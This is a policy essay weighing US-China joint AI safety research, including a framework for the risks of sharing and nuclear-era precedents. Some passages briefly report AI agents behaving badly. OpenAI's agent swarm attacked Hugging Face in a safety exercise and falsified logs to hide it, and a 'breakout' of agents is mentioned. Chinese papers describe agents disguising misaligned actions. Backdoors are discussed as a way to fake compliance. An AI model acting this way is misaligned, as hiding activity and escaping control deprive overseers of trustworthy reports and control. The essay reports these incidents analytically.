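A very large lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could. This is speculation, as is much of the case for what a lead would achieve. He also asks what kind of lead matters. Higher test scores do not by themselves produce drones, and the United States could have the best model while China has AI running in more of its factories and vehicles.

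Amodei wants to deny China chips, weights and the chance to copy American models, but he does not ask companies to keep alignment methods secret. He counts on other companies adopting safety techniques once somebody publishes them. Chinese researchers can read those publications too, so keeping research national would withhold less than it might seem. A joint programme would also have to offer more than Chinese engineers can already download.

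### What China might take from joint work

American officials already accuse Chinese companies of copying from American models remotely, and joint testing would give those companies a closer look. On 8 September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. The agencies thought it likely that the Chinese government knew, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Beijing called the accusation groundless, and its Commerce Ministry said many AI companies use distillation.

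Legislators in both American parties take the threat seriously. Anthropic reports that by May the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill against the practice.

The accusation matters for joint research because red-teaming looks like distillation. In both, someone sends a model many carefully chosen questions and records the answers. Staff from Alibaba, one of the six accused companies, contributed to the 2026 Singapore research agenda. An American official who believes the accusation could reasonably ask why the government should give such a company authorised access. Still, the alleged copying took place without any joint programme, and refusing to start one would not stop it.

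The other worry is that Beijing would join for appearances. Gewirtz recalls in ChinaTalk that Chinese officials at first rebuffed the Biden administration's proposal for safety talks. They agreed once they saw that the world was looking to the two powers for leadership and that they had little to lose by talking. A government that joins because it has little to lose has not shown that it will change anything at home.

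China's record since then is mixed. Anthropic says that as of last year only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a later count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that 5 of 10 leading developers had reported results alongside a release in the past year. The two counts cover different companies, so they don't establish a trend. Concordia also found that China's monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. Official safety talks with the United States were suspended at the time, so the growth is hard to attribute to diplomacy, and Chinese researchers evidently do not need such talks to work on safety.

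Chris McGuire, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations and a former National Security Council official, said in autumn 2026 that the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the limit of what the relationship can bear, VOA reports. His argument concerns incentives and does not depend on Chinese spying. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation. This is a reason to expect little from a joint laboratory. But McGuire also thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, so his assessment is hardly a reason to refuse talks.

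McGuire and Anthropic both think a narrow gap between American and Chinese AI makes cooperation harder, and Anthropic concludes that the United States should widen it. But if American chip controls left China two years behind, China would have new reasons to distrust an American safety proposal. Sebastian Mallaby, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, has argued that the controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026).

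The best reply to the fear of spying is that both sides would learn something. Former American officials interviewed in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) say safety talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Whether this exchange favors Washington depends on which side has more to hide. In a joint test of unreleased systems, the Americans would probably be showing the more valuable ones.

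### The same suspicion in Beijing

Chinese officials and state media suspect that American safety proposals are a way to hold China back. The Korea Times reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, warned that the autumn talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Washington had already cited national security to justify blacklists and export controls, so Beijing could easily see AI safety as the next justification.

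Amodei's essay is an example of this. In it, he asked China to cooperate on safety and asked Washington to keep China short of chips. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesman condemns "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the Commerce Ministry accuses the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Its editorial, quoted in The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, adds that excluding China would *raise* the risk of losing control of AI.

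State media have their own reasons to make this objection, but it is more than propaganda. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer argues that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but will not accept that China's progress is the problem, a premise on which the lead argument depends. However, based on China's conduct over COVID-19, she expects that it would close up after a major AI incident rather than share what had happened.

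### Research among allies

Allies can avoid much of this, and they already do a good deal of research together. Britain's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which no Chinese team could have accessed. Tests for biological weapons draw on secret knowledge, which the American and British governments have long exchanged. An American company could plausibly give a British evaluator a desk and a staff account, as Amodei's first step would require.

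The main group is the international network of AI safety institutes, founded by Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. These members have run joint tests, but the network is not a laboratory, and not all its members are allies in the strict sense. Singapore, for example, has no defence treaty with the United States, and it hosts the meetings where Chinese and American scientists draw up common research priorities.

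The Alignment Project is closer to a common research programme. The British government launched this international fund, led by Britain's institute, in July 2025 with about £15 million. Its backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, bringing the total to about £27 million, and the fund announced its first 60 grants, for projects in eight countries. Most of that research is probably still in progress, so it is too early to judge the results. But the fund went from launch to grants in about seven months, while the global safety funds that the Venice scientists proposed in 2024, which would include China, remain a proposal.

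Allies have disagreements, such as the friction between Washington and the EU over the AI Act. Amodei concedes that even coordination among companies in democracies is legally difficult in places and needs government help.

A more basic weakness is that allied researchers see only what Chinese developers choose to release. For now, they release quite a lot. In May Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open release and keeping their best models to themselves, but two months later Moonshot presented Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. Published weights, however, show only the finished model. OpenAI's swarm attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise and, according to VOA, tried to hide its activity by falsifying logs. If the same thing happened inside a Chinese company and did no visible damage abroad, allied testers might never hear of it.

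### Evidence that would change minds

The argument that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work would look much weaker if their lead grew and they kept releasing models at the same speed, because they would not have used the extra time for safety. Serious damage in the United States from a Chinese model well behind the frontier would also weaken the argument.

Supporters of joint research should watch how Chinese developers respond to published work. If someone repeated the DeepSeek test in two years and found that new Chinese models refused malicious requests as reliably as American ones, without any joint programme, publication would have achieved much of what joint research is meant to achieve. If the gap stayed wide even though the methods were freely available, the cause might be developers' incentives, which a shared laboratory would not change either.

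The new incident channel offers a fair test of Chinese intentions. Reporting a dangerous failure that outsiders had not yet discovered would cause Beijing some embarrassment, so it would be better evidence of good faith than attending a meeting. Concealing such a failure would support the view that China wants cooperation only for the standing it brings. Beijing can judge Washington similarly, by whether the United States keeps a safety exchange going during a quarrel over chips or suspends it to win a concession.

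The allied approach depends heavily on whether Chinese companies keep publishing their model weights. If the best Chinese models become as closed as the American ones, the allies will have to negotiate for access or do without it.

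## What sharing would add to safety and what it would give a rival

Researchers in both countries already publish much of their alignment work, so a joint research platform is worth having only for what it adds to what is already published. The rival would also receive anything it adds.

### What a platform would add to published work

Researchers released about 45,000 articles related to AI safety between 2018 and 2023, according to *Still a drop in the bucket* by the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks scientific publications worldwide. American authors contributed to 30 per cent of the articles, Europeans to 18 per cent and Chinese authors to 12 per cent. The count uses a very broad definition of safety. It also leaves out articles that appeared only in Chinese, so the Chinese figure is probably too low.

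Chinese teams even publish some security findings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that when the agent software OpenClaw became a national concern in China, researchers from Tsinghua University and Ant Group released a security framework for it, and another group disclosed a vulnerability together with a patch. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese papers on how agents fail, for example by putting the task above safety or disguising misaligned actions as legitimate ones.

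The most valuable thing a platform could add is probably the knowledge that companies do not publish. A developer can see its model misbehave during training, months before outsiders see it, and learns which repairs did not work. Failed repairs seldom make a good paper, but a list of them could save another team a lot of time.

A platform could also let researchers repeat experiments on each other's models, to check whether a fix that works on one company's model also works on another's. The Chinese side would gain more from this, because American teams can already work with Chinese open-weight models.

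Tests in more languages would be easier to arrange. Bucknall and colleagues point out that testing a language model well in many languages takes linguistic and cultural knowledge that no single country has. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request in English might answer it in Cantonese slang, and a tester in Guangzhou is more likely to think of trying the slang.

The two sides could also share computing power. Some safety experiments need very large models, which few universities can afford to run. A common pool of computers would help, but the United States restricts chip exports to China because computing power is useful for everything else in AI. The Chinese side would probably value this contribution most, but it would be the hardest for Washington to approve.

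Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that the two countries should first share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. American research on frontier safety is older, but he thinks the next breakthrough could just as easily come from China, where researchers have been inventive with far less computing power. There is room for a breakthrough, since Concordia AI's latest monitoring of frontier models found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated (*AI Safety in China*, May 2026).

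### Joint papers by American and Chinese scientists

Bucknall and colleagues use co-authorship to show that cooperation already happens. Their chart gives the annual percentage of American AI safety papers with co-authors in each of several other countries. A paper by an American, a Chinese and a British researcher counts once for China and once for Britain, so the percentages overlap. They excluded 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the chart ends in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT.

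Newer figures cover AI or technology as a whole, and they seem to conflict partly because some are numbers of papers and others are shares. WIRED's Will Knight found 141 collaborations between American and Chinese laboratories among the 5,290 papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2025, up from 134 among 4,497 in 2024. Their share of papers fell from 3.0 to 2.7 per cent.

Longer data series show a decline in collaboration. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney found in an analysis of 1.4 million publications that AI research collaboration between the US and China peaked in 2019, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026). *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling*, by the Australian think tank ASPI, puts the peak for 74 technologies in the same year. American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations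 in 2016, but in little more than a quarter by the time of ASPI's count. However, ETO, using the same tracker as Bucknall and colleagues, once found that the number of joint AI papers was still growing by about 3 per cent.

China also does not rank first among Americans' foreign co-authors in the neighbouring subject of bias in AI. *Whose fairness?* (2026), a study of research on that subject, counts 29 papers by Americans with British colleagues, 17 with Canadians, 14 with Germans and 13 with Chinese.

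*The Securitization of Science* (2026) warns that these numbers lag behind events, because a paper appears long after its authors agreed to work together. The numbers cannot yet show the effect of a dispute in March 2026, when NeurIPS announced that it would not review papers from institutions under US sanctions. The organisers withdrew the rule four days later and blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers, but China's main association of scientists still decided not to count papers at this year's conference as achievements. Ren Mengye of New York University, a former organiser quoted in The Wire China, sees very few collaborations between the two countries, if any.

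### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues have made the most careful attempt so far to work out what a rival would gain. They consider four risks. Joint work might improve AI everywhere, including capabilities nobody wants to spread. It might improve the rival's AI in particular. It might expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a power grid. It might also give a partner the chance to do deliberate harm.

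One risk of sharing is capability spillover, when a safety method also makes models more capable. Another is differential gain, when sharing helps one country more than its rival. If a method improves both countries' models equally, the spillover can be large with no differential gain. A method can also help the country that is behind catch up without pushing any model past the present frontier.

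The paper then rates each risk in four areas of research: verification, protocols (written procedures and standards), infrastructure (the software and computers that researchers use) and evaluation. The table gives the ratings and summarizes the reasons for them.

| Area | Improves AI everywhere | Improves the rival's AI in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
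| Verification | Minimal: confirms claims about a system without improving it | Minimal: the parties can check only properties they all know about | Minimal to moderate: may require details of chips or data centres | Minimal to moderate: a partner could plant a backdoor to fake compliance |
| Protocols | Minimal: puts existing knowledge in writing | Minimal: the parties can keep to shared knowledge | Minimal: the parties can leave out security topics | Minimal: nobody handles an AI system, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
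| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate: general tools also help ordinary AI development | Minimal to moderate: a rival could use the tools for its own models, though partners might notice | Moderate: may reveal details of existing national systems | Moderate: a partner could misuse computers or plant a backdoor |
| Evaluation | Minimal to moderate: elicitation methods can improve performance a little | Minimal to moderate: a rival learns better elicitation | Moderate: weapons and cyber tests draw on specialist knowledge | Minimal to moderate: joint tests may give a rival access to a model |

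The authors consider verification and protocols easier to cooperate on because the parties can limit them to things they already know. They compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let one another's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so the inspected country knows beforehand how much the inspector will see.

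There are exceptions. Formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, could reveal properties that even the developer didn't know about. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see its security measures, such as locks and cameras. One proposal to guard against backdoors is to develop verification tools in public and pay people who find flaws in them.

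The partners could use shared infrastructure and evaluations for purposes other than safety. Software that runs safety experiments quickly may run other experiments quickly too. A test for dangerous cyber skills gives anyone trying to build those skills a way to measure progress.

But the ratings cover broad areas, and some of the work in each area is much safer than its overall rating. According to the paper, testing whether a model produces false or biased content carries little risk, and testing the systems that monitor and restrain an AI is safer than testing the AI itself. A joint programme could do useful evaluation work for years without involving biological weapons.

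### Human feedback, elicitation and computing power

Three techniques show how differently the same concerns apply in practice.

Training on human feedback makes models more useful as well as safer, so if only one country had the method, sharing it would be a serious commercial decision. Everyone now has it, so sharing it would give nothing away and add no safety.

Researchers can compare a new method's effect on safety with its effect on performance. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) recommends this and gives the example of anomaly detection, in which a model recognises inputs unlike those it learned from. More accurate models tend to do this better, but researchers have also improved anomaly detection without raising accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) warns that if a safety score rises whenever a model becomes more capable, a developer can present capability gains as safety progress.

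Sheehan suggests that if a method would make a model "25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable", Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but neither safety nor capability has a common unit of measurement. A model that refuses 25 per cent more malicious requests is not necessarily any less likely to escape from its testing environment, and a 2 per cent gain in writing poetry would not worry US defence officials.

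Elicitation methods are much riskier to share. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step". This short instruction greatly improved results on many tasks, and developers have since built it into some of their products. A rival who learns such methods can get better performance from the models it already has, without further training.

Leaving elicitation methods out of the exchange would keep them secret, but then neither side could tell how far to trust a reassuring result. Sheehan acknowledges that testing for a capability is hard to separate from building it, and he suggests discussing testing methods more broadly if technical exchange is too risky.

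A method for attesting how much computing power a training run used is the least risky of the three to share. It might use tamper-resistant records from the chips, which an outsider could check. Knowing how many operations a company used does not help anyone build a better model, and Bucknall and colleagues expect research on such methods to have little effect on frontier capabilities. The methods could, however, expose details of the chips and the building that houses them. Because the methods are still immature, Bucknall and colleagues suggest backing them up with spot checks on chip shipments.

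Attestation's benefit to safety is indirect, however. It does not make a model refuse anything or stop it from deceiving its users, and it becomes valuable once governments or companies have agreed to limit training. Until then, although attestation is the safest thing to share, it may also prevent the fewest accidents.

### When a country gains by sharing

A simple rule puts these considerations together. A country gains by sharing a method if

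(*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) × *L* > *V*

Here *p*<sub>0</sub> is the chance of a serious accident in the rival's AI systems without sharing, and *p*<sub>1</sub> is the chance with sharing. *L* is the loss that such an accident would cause the sharing country. *V* is the value of the lead that country gives away.

Suppose the United States is considering whether to give China a method for controlling agents. The numbers in this example are invented. The chance of a serious accident in a Chinese system over a given period is 10 per cent, and the method would reduce it to 8 per cent. The accident would cost the United States $1,000 billion, so sharing the method saves it an expected $20 billion (2 per cent of $1,000 billion). If sharing also reduces the US lead over China, and that loss is worth $12 billion, the United States still gains a net $8 billion, even if China gives nothing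 in return.

This explains why it can be sensible for a government to help an enemy. The United States did so in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. It also explains why intelligent people disagree about AI. If someone puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 per cent, sharing saves at most $1 billion, even if the method works perfectly. But a person who fears human extinction puts *L* so high that hardly any lead is worth protecting.

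Sharing most methods that are already public would give a rival almost nothing, but it would also add little to safety because the rival can already use them. Sharing elicitation methods would give a rival a lot. Sharing attestation methods would give it little, but they would reduce accidents only if the two sides reached an agreement, which may never happen.

The rule covers sharing in only one direction. On a platform, findings go both ways, so each country should also count the accidents it avoids at home thanks to its partner's findings. If either country doesn't benefit overall, it will leave.

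### If the rival deploys sooner

The calculation assumed that China would release its system on the same day either way. But if a developer is holding a system back because it is unsafe, a safer method lets the developer release it earlier.

Suppose the 10 per cent chance is made up of 0.5 per cent for each of the 20 months the system is in use before some fixed date. (Adding monthly chances is slightly inaccurate, but close enough for small numbers.) The shared method cuts the monthly chance to 0.4 per cent, and the lead given away is still worth $12 billion. These figures are also invented.

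| Case | Monthly chance of accident | Months in use | Total chance | Expected US loss from accidents | Net gain from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.5% | 20 | 10% | $100bn | none |
| Sharing, same release date | 0.4% | 20 | 8% | $80bn | $8bn |
| Sharing, release 2 months sooner | 0.4% | 22 | 8.8% | $88bn | zero |
| Sharing, release 5 months sooner | 0.4% | 25 | 10% | $100bn | −$12bn |

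If the rival releases two months earlier, the United States breaks even. If it releases five months earlier, the method prevents no accidents on balance, and the United States has given away its lead for nothing. Beyond five months, sharing makes an accident more likely. The actual loss would be even greater, because a rival that releases sooner also narrows the gap further.

Economists call this response risk compensation. When something becomes safer, people take more risks with it. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a mathematical model of the problem by Robert Trager and four colleagues. Each developer chooses between stronger, riskier systems and weaker, safer ones. A safety breakthrough makes systems of every strength less dangerous, so a developer can build a stronger one without adding danger. Competition pushes developers to do so,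 and this can cancel the whole safety benefit.

A developer that is already building the strongest system it can, however, has nothing stronger to switch to, so a new safety method just makes its system safer. Shared methods may therefore do the most good with the most reckless rival, while a moderately careful one might respond to a small improvement by moving faster. Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely in practice that a safety improvement would increase total risk.

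In a preliminary draft, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) reach a related result for rival states. In their model, greater hostility never makes the race safer, but it makes a given safety improvement more likely to reduce the total danger. They also find that a capable country slightly behind a bitter enemy is tempted to cut corners on safety, and that the shared risk falls if it catches up. If that holds for AI, part of the lead that sharing gives away was making everyone less safe, and *V* should be lower. When hostility is milder, the result reverses and a close race is more dangerous.

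The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1-0528 model with safeguards that a US government test later found to be weak. Doubts about misuse evidently did not delay the release much, so better safeguards would not have sped it up much. But Sheehan notes that Chinese regulators require companies to register and test their models, and a method that helps a model pass could lead to an earlier release.

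Faster releases also hold back safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation in their work, so they will have made less progress by the time any given level of capability arrives. An early Chinese release that hurried American companies along would reduce the time for safety work in both countries.

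### What the framework leaves out

Bucknall and colleagues rated the risks of sharing in each area but did not investigate the benefits, so a government cannot judge from their table whether any exchange is worthwhile. Protocols get the lowest rating for every risk, yet a joint document about good practice might change nothing. Cooperation on evaluation is rated riskier but could still be more worthwhile.

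The table also has no ratings for training methods that make models behave well, such as human feedback, or for research on models' internal workings. Both are central parts of alignment research. The authors call their list of areas incomplete, so the table is not a guide to the whole field.

The ratings are the authors' judgement. They explain their reasons well, but they do not define "moderate" or report how much they disagreed among themselves. They rate none of the sixteen combinations above moderate. One author, Bengio, favours international cooperation. An export-control official rating the same list might well have put joint tests of biological capabilities higher.

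The paper also dates from April 2025, before the agents of 2026, and its fourth risk concerns a human partner who misuses access. If the July breakout of OpenAI's agents had happened on computers shared by American and Chinese teams, each government would have had to decide very quickly whether it was an accident or an attack. Joint testing now also carries a risk from the model itself, so "minimal to moderate" seems too low for a joint test of a frontier agent.

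### Measurements that would help

Researchers could estimate several of the disputed quantities, starting with how much a new safety method improves safety and how much it improves capability. They could train one copy of an open-weight model with the method and another without it, then run the same tests on both. The safety tests would have to measure something that does not simply improve with general ability, as *Safetywashing* recommends. Repeating the experiment on an American and a Chinese model would show whether the method helps one side more.

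The value of elicitation secrets can also be measured. An American and a Chinese team could separately test the same public model and exchange only their highest scores. If the scores match, neither side has much to lose by discussing methods. A large gap would mean that one team knows something important and the other has been underestimating its own models. Either team could hold back its best methods, so a match would be weaker evidence than a gap.

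It is harder to tell whether a new safety method changes a model's release date. Someone would need to know when the developer planned to release the model, when it adopted the method and whether the plan then changed. Companies rarely publish such plans. Anthropic has promised to admit an outside evaluator with an employee's access, who could find this out there, but no Chinese developer is known to have made a similar offer.

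Serious accidents are too rare to provide useful statistics, so researchers would have to rely on lesser failures and near misses. Bucknall and colleagues note that existing databases of AI incidents draw on news articles, and that incidents not covered in the news may matter for estimating risk. A common definition of an incident would at least let the two countries compare their records. It is one of the easiest things they could agree on, and without it neither can tell whether a shared method is preventing incidents.

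No experiment will determine what a lead in AI is worth. One official may think a six-month lead could decide a war over Taiwan, while another may think it would bring six months of extra software sales. They could accept every measurement described here and still disagree about whether to share.

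## Nuclear-era exchanges of safety technology

The United States shared safety technology with its nuclear rivals several times during and after the Cold War, and advocates of joint AI research often cite these exchanges as precedents. The exchanges ranged from a public speech about a new kind of lock to long visits between weapons laboratories.

### Permissive action links

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in the arming system of a nuclear weapon. The soldiers who guard the weapon do not have the code, which their superiors send with the order to use the weapon. Thieves or rebellious officers could therefore seize a weapon and still be unable to set it off. The United States began installing these locks in the early 1960s, first on weapons it kept in Europe.

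The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to adopt permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that guarded American nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, John McNaughton, gave a speech at the University of Michigan explaining the locks' purpose and general principle but not their circuits. Bucknall and colleagues note that early PALs were simple enough to explain without compromising weapon secrets. The administration could share this information without a treaty or a Soviet reply. The Soviet Union later used coded locks of its own, though it is hard to establish how much they owed to the American example.

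In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that how easily a safety technology passes between rivals depends on the technology itself as well as on goodwill. A rival can build a simple device from the general idea, but a complex one requires tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and cannot fully write down, so experts from both countries have to talk at length. With nuclear weapons, those conversations soon come close to secrets about warhead design. Governments are more likely to allow them if the experts already know and trust one another.

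China also sought American help with permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, was asked about them by his hosts when he visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen in 1982. *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) reports that the US Energy Department refused to help, saying that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade it. That reading is debatable, because the treaty bans helping countries without nuclear weapons to make them, and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

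By 1994, Siegfried Hecker, who later ran Los Alamos, had more reason to worry about Chinese weapons. He and his colleagues believed that the warheads lacked one-point safety, meaning that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at a single point could cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also suspected that Russia had already helped China with permissive action links (PALs).

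Ding's theory fits the American refusal, since the locks had become more complex by the 1980s and the two countries' weapons scientists hardly knew each other. But a cautious legal department could also have led to the refusal, and there are too few cases to distinguish between the explanations.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the PAL case to AI and concludes that early contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. It still considers technical cooperation with China risky, and suggests that risk management protocols and incident reporting would be safer.

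### Measuring explosions from abroad

American and Soviet scientists worked together much more closely on measuring nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, signed in 1974, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate did not consent to ratification for 16 years, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough.

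Both governments had planned to rely on seismology. An underground explosion shakes the earth, and stations thousands of kilometres away record the waves. Seismologists first calculate the magnitude from the height and duration of those waves, then convert it into a yield, the energy released, with a formula:

*M* = *a* + *b* log *q* + *c*

*M* is the magnitude and *q* is the yield in kilotons. Scientists find *a* and *b* from past explosions of known yield. The last term, *c*, corrects for the rock under the test site.

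That correction caused years of trouble. The hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, while the rock under the main Soviet site, in Kazakhstan, lets them through more easily. An explosion in Kazakhstan therefore looks bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. The United States had seen the problem in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons.

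van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain what followed. In 1977 a US Air Force scientific panel accepted that a correction was necessary, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested. Soviet tests near the limit continued to look too big, and from 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few tests still appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but no more than random error would produce. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group that took part in this dispute, so the account is not neutral. The statistical argument does not depend on his politics, however.

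American officials described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two. For a 150-kiloton explosion, that means 95 per cent of estimates fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that the Soviet Union could therefore test at 300 kilotons and appear to be within the 150-kiloton limit. Van der Vink and Paine put the chance of that at 1 in 40. If the errors are random, the chance that two such tests would both appear to be within the limit is 1 in 1,600. A 300-kiloton test is equally likely to appear to exceed 600 kilotons.

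Scientists can reduce random errors by combining different types of seismic wave. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*F* = *K*<sup>1/√*n*</sup>

Combining three seismic methods of estimating a nuclear test's yield, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.5. Some of the useful waves fade with distance, so the combination works best with stations inside the testing country.

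Getting stations into the Soviet Union was as much a political problem as a technical one. In 1979 the United States proposed a station in Obninsk, Russia, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, and new American limits on technology transfer prevented the United States from supplying its own equipment.

Private scientists succeeded where the governments had failed. In 1986 the NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. A temporary halt in Soviet testing made it easier to admit foreigners. The Americans could study the local rock and record earthquakes and distant explosions, but when Soviet testing resumed in 1987, they had to switch off their instruments during the tests. The stations could not settle the argument about yields, but they showed that the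 Soviet Union would allow American instruments into an area it had long kept closed.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The Reagan administration preferred another method, CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about ten metres from the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. Instruments measure how quickly the cable shortens, and scientists calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

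CORRTEX needs the host's cooperation and careful preparation. For a test near the limit, a one-metre error in the distance between bomb and cable changes the yield estimate by about 50 kilotons. The administration claimed the method was accurate to within a factor of 1.3, but only for explosions above 50 kilotons in familiar rock.

Scientists disagreed about whether CORRTEX was necessary. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that the remote seismic techniques of the time were not accurate enough for effective verification. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly better than well-calibrated seismic measurement. The two views are compatible, because nobody had yet calibrated the Soviet site well.

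The US and Soviet governments decided at their Washington summit in December 1987 to try the verification methods together, according to a White House statement held by the Reagan Library (1988). In the resulting Joint Verification Experiment, each country exploded one bomb at its own site, in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September. Scientists from both countries measured the yield at both sites. They could see the preparations and compare instruments, but the bomb designs remained secret. The Soviet Union also gave the United States the yields of five past tests and agreed to their release, but the US government refused to publish them.

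The Nevada results embarrassed the Americans. According to van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX measured the explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using the distant stations that American officials had called unreliable, estimated it at 140. The American ambassador to the talks insisted that the test was clearly below the limit. After the second test, the White House nevertheless declared that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and urged Moscow to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988).

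The new protocol of 1990 allowed both sides' methods, on-site measurement of the shock wave and seismic monitoring inside the testing country, for tests planned above 50 kilotons. The Senate consented unanimously that September, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017), this was the first time the two countries had agreed to share data from their nuclear testing programmes.

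The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, on 24 October, so the United States never used the new rules on a Soviet explosion.

The scientists who took part valued the contact with their counterparts. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and later became Russia's atomic energy minister, as saying that the main result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists. Such recollections may be favorable because they come from people who enjoyed the experience, but many of the same people and institutions did go on to work together after the Soviet Union collapsed.

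Van der Vink and Paine give a less flattering account of American motives. CORRTEX works only when a country announces a test and lets inspectors drill beside the bomb, so it can't detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official said some colleagues saw this as an advantage, because time spent on CORRTEX would delay a complete test ban.

### American and Russian laboratories

The Soviet collapse in December 1991 left Russia with huge stocks of nuclear material, weak security and scientists whose pay was losing its value. Neither country had planned for this danger. The directors of American and Russian weapons laboratories, including Hecker, began visiting each other early in 1992.

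The laboratories started with basic science, including experiments that used explosives to generate powerful magnetic fields for fusion research. Working together gave the scientists a reason to trust each other before they began helping to secure Russia's poorly guarded nuclear material. The scientists kept warhead designs secret. Both governments had to approve the work, but by Hecker's account the laboratories had considerable freedom in how they ran it. Much of the money came from the American Cooperative Threat Reduction programme.

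American assistance helped Russian sites install better fences, detectors and systems for tracking plutonium and uranium. The assistance served American interests directly, because a terrorist group could have used stolen material against the United States.

Cooperation survived earlier quarrels between the governments but declined sharply after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The US government restricted contacts between the laboratories, and in December Russia ended most of the remaining joint work to secure nuclear material in Russia. The scientists had built trust over more than twenty years, but this was not enough to keep the programme going once the two governments no longer wanted it.

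### American and Chinese laboratories

The exchange with China took longer to develop and lasted a much shorter time. Chinese scientists first visited Los Alamos in 1978, and some later spent months there on fundamental physics. In 1990 China's weapons programme let five Americans visit its test site and laboratories. Three of them had links to American intelligence, and the Chinese knew it. When Chinese weapons scientists asked to see the Nevada test site in 1994, the Energy Department refused.

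Hecker visited China's main weapons laboratory that October and found its staff open and eager to cooperate. They discussed laser fusion, computing, weapons safety and the protection of nuclear material with him, but did not mention that their colleagues were conducting a nuclear test that week.

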